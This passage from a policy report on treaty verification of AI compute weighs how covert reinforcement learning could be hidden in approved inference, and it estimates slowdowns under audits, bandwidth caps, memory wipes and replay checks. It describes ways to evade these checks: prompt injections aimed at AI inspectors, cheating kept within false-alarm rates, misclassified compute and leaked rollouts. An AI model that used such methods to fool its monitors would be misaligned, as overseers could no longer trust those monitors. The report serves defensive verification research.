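Companies could also publish internal work. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend a minimum share of compute, starting at around 5 percent, on safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the research and give the benefits to its competitors. Publication works less well against covert reinforcement learning, because publishing rollouts doesn't stop a hidden project from training on them.

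None of these rules affects rollouts that already exist. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate data before a pause. At the example site, a month of text generated at full rate would take up about 51 terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

### Automated inspectors

Checking what approved inference is used for requires reading some of the traffic. A person could not read enough of it and should not see most of it, so *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that AI inspectors read a sample inside the isolated evaluation site. The draft distinguishes this task, which requires judging whether a reply served a banned purpose, from the mechanical task of comparing a model against the approved list.

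The draft cites several precedents for automated inspection. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude, which reads a recording of a chip's activity and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the evidence it relied on. In their demonstration, the inspector distinguished training from inference and estimated the size of the model running on the chip, but did not judge what the replies were used for. Anthropic's tool Clio analyzes how customers use Claude and shows its developers only general summaries. It can detect coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately did not connect it to automatic enforcement. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". These systems make automated inspection plausible, but they do not show that an inspector can distinguish a covert rollout from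 a customer's request.

A set of rollouts may have recognizable features, such as many attempts at the same task, tasks with known answers, and no follow-up to the replies. But software companies testing a product and researchers running benchmarks produce similar traffic. Text from the prover might also contain prompt injections, which are instructions meant to mislead the inspector. *A system overview* lists resistance to prompt injection as an open problem.

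Commenters on the draft objected that inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore the real ones. One added that a prover could keep its cheating within the normal rate of false alarms, so that the verifier gets used to dismissing alarms.

A rough calculation for the example site supports the objection. The site handles about 89 million requests a day, so a replay server that checks 0.1 percent of them would give the inspector 89,000 to read. If the inspector wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest requests, it would raise about 890 false alarms a day. If 1 percent of all requests were covert and the inspector recognized half of them, it would also raise about 445 correct alarms. Two-thirds of its alarms would still be false, so the prover could plausibly deny any one of them.

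The daily total would be harder to explain away, because it would rise from about 890 to 1,330, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than 90. The verifier's main uncertainty would be how much the false-alarm rate changes for innocent reasons, such as a popular new product. If that rate could drift from 1 to 1.1 percent unnoticed, covert requests could make up about 0.2 percent of the traffic, equivalent to two racks. If the prover disguised its requests so well that the inspector recognized only 5 percent of them, they could take up about 25 racks. So even a mediocre inspector could limit covert use, if someone tested it against realistic disguises.

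A high total would justify an investigation but would not identify the culprit. *A system overview* calls for testing to learn what typical false alarms look like, and for an agreed procedure that ends by attributing each problem to error or malice. It leaves the design of that procedure to later work.

False alarms would also matter less if a flag did not amount to an accusation. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limiting the compute that companies spend on improving AI. They consider it much more acceptable to count harmless work toward the limit than to leave out work that speeds up progress. A treaty could likewise count suspicious requests toward the developer's internal allowance, and neither side would have to prove bad faith. If the allowance were 5 percent of compute, a false-alarm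 rate of 1 percent would use up about a fifth of it.

### Logging compute by purpose

The most detailed proposal for tracking purpose comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to publish how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify it, and then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. The process would work as follows:

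1. The company logs every workload. Each entry gives the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the period, and the user or owner. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

2. It converts the hours for different chips into a common unit, sorts the workloads by purpose using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute was idle.

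3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.

4. The auditor checks the disclosure.

Rollouts for reinforcement learning count as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. The company divides internal inference into capabilities and safety work, and rollouts that help train a more capable model count as capabilities work. Customer traffic that the company later trains on also counts as capabilities work, even if the company trains only on a paraphrase. In principle, this covers the fixed-model case, because the classification depends on how the text is used and not on which model wrote it.

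In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent and raises the share that serves customers to 51 percent. This has a drawback for a verifier concerned about fixed-model rollouts, because it enlarges the customer share, where those rollouts are hardest to recognize.

The random sample of projects would be a useful check on the other categories. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 projects, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute classed as non-capabilities research were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2 percent were mislabeled, the chance would be 45 percent for a single report but would grow over successive reports. Readers would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from its description.

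Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without the executives' knowledge. They say that two of the seven attacks they list, using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, need no explicit deception. A prover who generated rollouts through a friendly customer could be doing both. Lifland (2026) argues more broadly in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research could be evaded by doing the banned work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

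Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and no one has measured it in an audit, so a verifier should treat it as a target for now.

Outside auditing is still at an early stage. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that they will have access to some of the company's checkpoints, code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The first assessments concern model safety, and auditing all the company's compute would be a different and much larger job.

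### What a 6 percent error would allow

At the example site, 6 percent is 60 racks, slightly more than the 50 a prover would have if it hid 5 percent of its compute. The audit covers only the monitored chips, so the two amounts add up. A prover that hid 5 percent of its compute and had 6 percent of the rest misclassified would have 10.7 percent available for covert training.

The next table shows the overall slowdown if misclassified compute could train at full speed. The last column assumes a reported capabilities share of 20 percent and an error of 6 percent of that share, or 1.2 percent of the monitored compute.

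| Hidden compute | No error | Error of 6% of monitored compute | Error of 1.2% of monitored compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 9 | 16 |
| 1.4% | 71 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 16 | 77 |

If 5 percent of compute is hidden, a 6 percent error in the audit halves the slowdown. If only 0.1 percent is hidden, the error matters far more than the hidden chips do, and finding more of them would not raise the slowdown above 17-fold. An audit this accurate could not come close to the 1,000-fold target by itself.

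Dean and Larsen had the more modest aim of delaying an explosive acceleration of AI research. In the version they posted on the AI Futures Project's blog, they estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay it by a year. A 6 percent error is tolerable for that purpose, since the true share would be at most about 21 percent. They expect the delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

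The same error would do less damage if the other checks were in place. Recomputation and memory wipes would prevent the 60 misclassified racks from running new checkpoints. This would limit the quality of their rollouts, which could only come from the declared model. The audit would limit the number of rollouts, but these racks could still produce about a million a day, and the measurement suggested earlier would show how useful those are.

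Idle compute also needs checking. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of the company's chips are idle, which is more than the entire estimated error. Electricity meters could confirm that the racks holding those chips are off, which is much easier than telling one kind of inference from another.

### What users would give up

Many business customers pay for zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes their prompts and replies after answering. For these customers, the company would keep the account, the model and the number of tokens in Dean and Larsen's logs, but no transcript. Auditors would have to judge the purpose of the traffic from this information alone.

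If 30 percent of the example site's traffic came with zero retention, inspectors could not read the output of 300 racks, six times the 50 hidden racks in the 5 percent estimate. The treaty could limit such traffic to a small share or allow it only for customers the verifier had investigated. It could also require the provider to keep every record for a few minutes, until the verifier had chosen its sample, and then delete the records not chosen. About 99.9 percent of requests would then be deleted unread, but the verifier could not check them later with better software.

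Recomputation already requires giving the replay server the original prompt. Checking what the inference was used for is more intrusive, because the inspector has to understand what the customer was doing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that network taps could threaten users' privacy if auditors used them carelessly, and suggests that AI auditors could help because an operator can erase their memory after each task.

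How much the verifier learns depends on what the inspector may report. An inspector that gave one of four answers for each of 89,000 daily requests could send up to 22 kilobytes a day, enough to reveal a trade secret or the gist of many conversations. If it reported only the day's total number of alarms, it would send about 17 bits. The verifier would then need details only when the total was suspiciously high. The two sides could agree in advance on who may read a customer's words when that happens.

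Even with these limits, each request would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being read by a program that a foreign government had helped choose. Companies would have to tell their customers this. Some hospitals, law firms and government agencies would probably stop using the service or ask for their own racks, which the verifier would have to monitor another way.

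## Judging a complete installation

Each of these checks leaves a gap, but a covert training run must exploit several gaps at once. A verifier therefore has to judge the installation as a whole, since a weak check may be good enough if a stronger one catches what it misses.

### Clymer's scenario

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer works through one such combination, in which a developer has 95 percent of its chips under monitoring and 5 percent in secret data centers. Each monitored rack is capped at 100 kilobytes a second, and the verifier recomputes a sample of the replies. Clymer supposes that about 1 percent of the output could be false without raising suspicion, which he takes to be the level in current prototypes. A rack using its whole allowance could then send out about 1 kilobyte of unapproved data a second.

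Ordinary training would take centuries under these conditions, because a 10-gigabyte gradient would take about four months to leave a rack and a run near the frontier needs at least thousands of updates in sequence. Clymer estimates that larger batches would reduce the number of exchanges less than tenfold. He considers it more feasible to train the racks separately and merge the results every few days. An update to his 100-gigabyte model, compressed 100-fold, would take 12 days to leave a rack. With the same compression, an update to the example site's model, which is ten times larger, would take four months.

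He thinks that reinforcement learning would probably work even with current algorithms:

1. The monitored racks generate rollouts and the hidden chips compute the updates.

2. The hidden chips make up 5 percent of the total, so they can digest only about 5 percent of the rollouts. The developer would have to discard the rest anyway.

3. The replay tolerance lets out about 1 percent. The developer keeps the best 1 percent instead of the best 5, which Clymer doubts would be a big problem.

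4. A compressed update of 3 gigabytes reaches each rack in about eight hours. This is roughly 100 times slower than current practice, but he expects training to tolerate it.

Clymer concludes that training would hardly slow at all. He then names three stricter measures, any one of which would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms:

- Proof of work or proof of memory that accounts for more than 95 percent of the monitored computation. The remainder would add little to what the hidden chips could do alone.
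- Memory wipes every few minutes, so that a 3-gigabyte upload never finishes.
- Recomputation with a leak below 0.01 percent. The developer would have to discard 9,999 rollouts out of 10,000, far more than in any published method he had seen.

When he wrote the essay, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. In a later, more hopeful note, he writes that proof of memory and recomputation are probably workable, but he does not report that anyone has met the thresholds.

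### The thresholds at the example site

An upper limit on the speed of covert training is enough to test the argument. Suppose that covert training runs as fast as it would on the hidden racks plus every monitored rack whose rollouts reach them, that generation takes 90 percent of an ordinary run, and that the prover keeps one rollout in 16, which is about as few as Xu and colleagues' experiment supports.

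The example site's 1,000 racks could generate about 17 million long rollouts a day. A 1 percent leak would let out 170,000 a day, as many as 160 racks produce after filtering. Adding 50 hidden racks would give the equivalent of 210 racks, so training would be about five times slower than an unrestricted run on 1,000 racks. With the hidden racks alone, it would be 20 times slower.

Clymer's claim that training would hardly slow depends on keeping only one rollout in 100, which would let every rack contribute. Xu and colleagues' results do not show that such heavy filtering works. But the prover could also compress the text. If compression halved the size of each rollout, 320 monitored racks could contribute and training would slow by less than a factor of three. The installation Clymer describes is therefore inadequate even if he is too optimistic about filtering.

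His 95 percent threshold for accounting makes sense only given his estimate of hidden compute. It leaves 50 monitored racks unexplained, which could at most double the speed of 50 hidden racks. If the prover had only one hidden rack, they could make it up to 51 times faster. The unexplained share should be no larger than the hidden share, so a verifier who had reduced hidden compute to 0.1 percent would need to account for 99.9 percent of the monitored racks.

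The threshold for wipes is stricter than it needs to be to stop a 3-gigabyte update. At 100 kilobytes a second, a wipe every eight hours is just often enough to stop that update. A wipe every five minutes would stop updates 100 times smaller but take up 55 to 90 percent of the racks' time. Knowing the size of the smallest useful update would therefore save the verifier a great deal of money.

A leak of 0.01 percent would let out 1,700 rollouts a day, the filtered output of fewer than two racks. This threshold works well whether the prover has 50 hidden racks or one. It also works against merging, since a 10-gigabyte update would need about 30 years to leave a rack. However, it will be difficult to meet with a statistical tolerance. For a vocabulary that needs 17 bits per token, 0.01 percent is 0.0017 bits per token, less than a tenth of the lowest leak that Rinberg and colleagues derived.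 Exact replay is more likely to meet the threshold.

### Three installations

The next table compares three installations, all capped at 100 kilobytes a second in each direction. The loose one is Clymer's scenario. The middle one adds memory accounting and a wipe every eight hours, and the strict one uses exact replay with more frequent wipes.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Statistical, 1% leak | Statistical, 0.1 bits per token | Exact |
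| Memory accounted for | None | 95% | 99% |
| Time between wipes | No wipes | 8 hours | 50 minutes |
| Generating capacity left | 1,000 racks | 50 racks (assumed) | 10 racks (assumed) |
| Largest update that can be loaded | Any size, given time | 2.9 GB (calculated) | 300 MB (calculated) |
| Share of the site's possible rollouts that can leave | 1% (assumed) | 0.4% (from measurements) | 0.01% (assumed) |
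| Overhead | 1% | 9% | 12–30% |
| Weakest assumption | Severe filtering ruins training | Useful updates are larger than 2.9 GB | Rollouts from the declared model teach little |

The overhead includes the replay server, the time spent on wipes and, in the strict case, a loss of up to 20 percent from deterministic software. It excludes the memory checks, whose overhead nobody seems to have measured on a working service, and whatever developers lose when inspectors remove the fast network. The strict column also assumes that a wipe takes 6 minutes. At Amodo's estimate of 43 minutes, wiping alone would take up almost half of the site's capacity.

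Few of these figures come from direct measurement. Researchers measured the replay leak and the effect of filtering on models far smaller than the example site's, and nobody has timed a wipe on a whole rack. Both accounting percentages and the 0.01 percent leak are targets. The 3-gigabyte update is an assumption about what a frontier model would need.

The verdict depends on these assumptions much more for some installations than for others. The next table shows the minimum slowdown the verifier could count on.

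| Conditions | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% hidden, 3 GB updates | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% hidden, cap raised to 10 MB/s | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 5% hidden, 100 MB updates | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.1% hidden, 3 GB updates | 7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% hidden, cap raised to 10 MB/s | 7 | 20 | 380 |
| 0.1% hidden, 100 MB updates | 7 | 20 | 380 |

The middle installation works only while updates stay above 2.9 gigabytes. If the cap is looser or the updates are smaller, new weights arrive long before the next wipe, and all 50 unexplained racks can contribute. This halves the slowdown if 5 percent of chips are hidden. If only 0.1 percent are hidden, the slowdown falls from 1,000-fold to 20-fold, which wastes most of the effort put into finding hidden chips.

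The strict installation loses much less when updates get through, because exact replay still stops most of the rollouts from leaving. If a verifier could have only one of Clymer's three measures, exact replay would be the best choice. Its effect does not depend on update size, and with it in place, it matters less whether the cap is 100 kilobytes or 10 megabytes a second.

A year of covert training at a 5-fold slowdown equals about ten weeks of unrestricted training. At 20-fold it equals 18 days, and at 1,000-fold about nine hours.

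These slowdowns leave out rollouts that the declared model generates for customers secretly working for the prover. In the earlier estimate for automated inspectors, such customers could use between 2 and 25 racks without standing out. If their rollouts were as useful as those from an up-to-date checkpoint, the strict installation's 1,000-fold slowdown would fall to between 330-fold and 38-fold. They are probably less useful, but no one has measured by how much. Under a strict installation, how useful they are matters more than any further improvement to the cap or the wipes.

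Engineers cannot decide how much slowdown is enough. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections. A ban on AI training could likewise cover pretraining but leave out reinforcement learning.

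### Better algorithms

Most of Clymer's proposals restrict communication, and they work because training currently needs much more of it than inference does. Clymer himself sees no reason why this must remain true. Tiny experts or rarely merged specialists might work at the frontier. He also wonders whether training needs gradients at all, since evolutionary methods can improve a model by running it.

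He also expects that updates could become far smaller. A video of someone tripping over a shoelace takes a lot of storage, but the lesson, to tie your shoe next time, fits in a few words. If models could share what they learned in such a form, the updates would fit easily within even a strict bandwidth cap.

Covenant-72B, the largest demonstration of low-communication pretraining, still used far less compute than frontier models. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), each participant used eight Nvidia B200 chips, and the model was trained on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly one-eightieth of the number used for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

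A developer might also make progress without any large training run. Clymer suggests that every rack could train its own small model every few hours, and only the results would have to leave the rack. His example is a model the size of GPT-3, which seems too large. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take a rack of 100 H100s about three months at 40 percent utilization. In four hours, the same rack could train a model with about 2 billion parameters, assuming 20 tokens of data per parameter. The whole example site could still run 6,000 such experiments a day.

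Bandwidth caps would do almost nothing to stop this, but other checks would. Accounting for 99 percent of the site would leave room for about 60 experiments a day, which is less than 50 hidden racks could run on their own. A wipe every 50 minutes would interrupt a four-hour run. Power measurements could also help, because the experiments are real training. The objection is therefore strongest against an installation that relies mainly on restricting communication.

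None of the checks prevents better algorithms from making the hidden chips more productive. If researchers found a way to train with a tenth of the computation, a 1,000-fold slowdown relative to today's methods would become 100-fold.

Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around his stricter measures, if they can at all. He thinks that could be enough, because if building the measures takes a year and defeating them takes another, governments would have two years to develop more robust security features for the chips themselves.

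This estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the research. Clymer says the estimate could not be relied on if an agreement began when AI systems could already invent new algorithms quickly, although limits on communication might still slow development considerably. An inference-only rule would not remove this danger, because a developer could ask an approved model to look for better training methods. Only the restrictions on AI research and on what people use inference for would cover that request.

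A year is also short compared with the pause some advocates want. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small. If so, the first installation only has to last until a better one replaces it, and work on the replacement should start before someone defeats the first.

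### What exists in late 2026

Engineers have tested parts of most of these checks, but there is no public record of anyone running them together. The table gives the most advanced public test of each check and the largest remaining gap.

| Measure | Most advanced test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap | Monitoring on four A100 chips; limiter prototype for a single tray | No test with reinforcement learning |
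| Traffic recorder | Simulation at 39 megabits a second | Hardware about 8,000 times faster |
| Statistical replay | Models of up to 30 billion parameters | No test on covert checkpoints |
| Exact replay | Repeated runs on real chips; software copy of a 4-billion-parameter model | Production services and frontier models |
| Memory wipe | Complete wipe of a Raspberry Pi; speed tests on an H200 server | Whole racks, switches and disks |
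| Power measurement | A single H200 | Recognizes training but not covert rollouts |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A 400-billion-parameter model on one H100 | Long conversations and ordinary arithmetic |
| Isolated evaluation site | Design only | Everything has yet to be built and attacked |

The proofs have advanced furthest in the size of model they can handle. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve needs only one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 290 gigabytes in the host computer, because it streams the model's weights through the processor in pieces. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could contribute to a toolkit for verifying rules on the pace of AI development. But Ticong reports that the code's page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and that Anthropic has announced no plans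 to build it into its commercial services.

People developing verification systems are more optimistic about the engineering than the table might suggest. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a field working on basic tools and pilots, and gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim developers should be able to prove. *If you can't trust, then verify* proposes a "Glass Perimeter", in which optical splitters give both sides a copy of everything that enters or leaves a building. Its author calls the design early-stage but thinks most of the remaining work is combining existing technologies at a reasonable cost.

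Estimates range from a few months for a demonstration of the traffic recorder to as much as two years for the technology behind Plan A. Clymer expects his stricter measures to take around a year to implement. The people who made these estimates all work on verification or support it, and a demonstration falls well short of an installation that has survived determined attacks. Equipping every licensed data center would take more time for manufacturing, inspection and negotiation. Two years looks more realistic than one for a middle installation, and nobody has shown that a strict one could be ready in that time.

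States could still agree to a pause sooner. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It requires operators to switch off their AI chips where checks cannot give enough assurance, and inspectors to keep verifying that the chips stay off. With poor verification technology, people would then lose AI services, but the ban would be no less reliable. David (in Somerville) concludes that verification tools closer to completion make a treaty less burdensome and more likely.

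A smaller service could run under direct supervision in the meantime. According to *notes on software based compute usage verification*, software checks are probably not worth the trouble if the aim is only to let both countries use a fixed model on some chips. It would be simpler to put those chips in a data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each chip together. This would avoid most of the cryptography, but it would be hard to extend to every commercial data center in the world.

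Other researchers would change the chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday describe a pause of about ten years during which manufacturers would make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. This would make pretraining on new hardware impractical, but the chips would generate rollouts as well as any other, so a prover could still use them alongside older chips hidden elsewhere. Holliday mentions that manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models, which would do more against covert reinforcement learning.

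### Pausing training or verifying it

All this work assumes that states want to stop training altogether. They might instead allow some training under agreed limits, such as a ceiling on the computation in each run. The verifier would then have to check the training itself.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against betting entirely or mostly on inference checks, both technically and politically. She does not argue that these checks are useless or that researchers should turn straight to verifying training. She notes that verifying training is arguably more demanding but would let some training continue. She wrote in December 2026, when she saw growing interest among verification researchers in putting inference first.

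The political side of that bet does look risky. Lifland quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If governments agree and choose to slow development instead, a tool that can only certify the absence of training will not be able to verify compliance with their rule.

The AI Futures Project recommends the opposite order. According to Lui, AI 2040 proposes inference-only verification first and verified training later. This fits the group's wider strategy. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

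There is also a technical case for this order. Under an inference-only rule, any unapproved weights on a monitored rack are a violation. If some training is legal, the racks will hold many new weights and gradients, and the verifier has to decide whether they belong to a permitted run. In a discussion of *A system overview*, one reader asked whether Cankaya's design would have to forbid training across several data centers, since data sent between them might be going to unmonitored chips instead. The reader suggested requiring that everything leaving one monitored site match what arrives at another.

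*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) contains the most detailed plan for checking training. The developer commits to its dataset, starting weights and architecture before the run. At every step, the chips hash selected intermediate results, while network taps hash the traffic between machines. An auditor picks steps at random. For each one, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the earlier hashes.

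Earlier estimates put the overhead of proving training at around 500,000-fold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of it by proving only the sampled steps, and estimate an overhead of about 2 to 10 percent for the training run, not counting the work of producing the proofs. Most of that overhead comes from making the calculations repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. With one common way of splitting a model across chips, repeatable settings currently reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent, so that method needs new software.

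The proposal estimates that a deployable proof of concept will take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips, and lists 13 open problems. The design covers pretraining of models that use their whole network for every token, but does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centers. It is a promising start on verifying pretraining, but it cannot yet help detect the covert reinforcement learning that inference checks are meant to catch.

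Inference checks would still be needed even if training were verified. A developer with an approved training run could generate extra rollouts on racks it had declared as serving customers, then use those rollouts in the approved run or a hidden one. A limit on training would therefore have little effect unless the verifier also knew what the inference racks were doing.

Tools for verifying inference are therefore worth building first, whichever agreement states choose. But under Plan A, training would resume after the first stage. If researchers wait until then to start developing a training verification system that takes three years, negotiators will have to choose between a longer pause, which the plan advises against, and training that nobody can check. Lui's warning is most persuasive as a reason to fund work on verifying both inference and training now.
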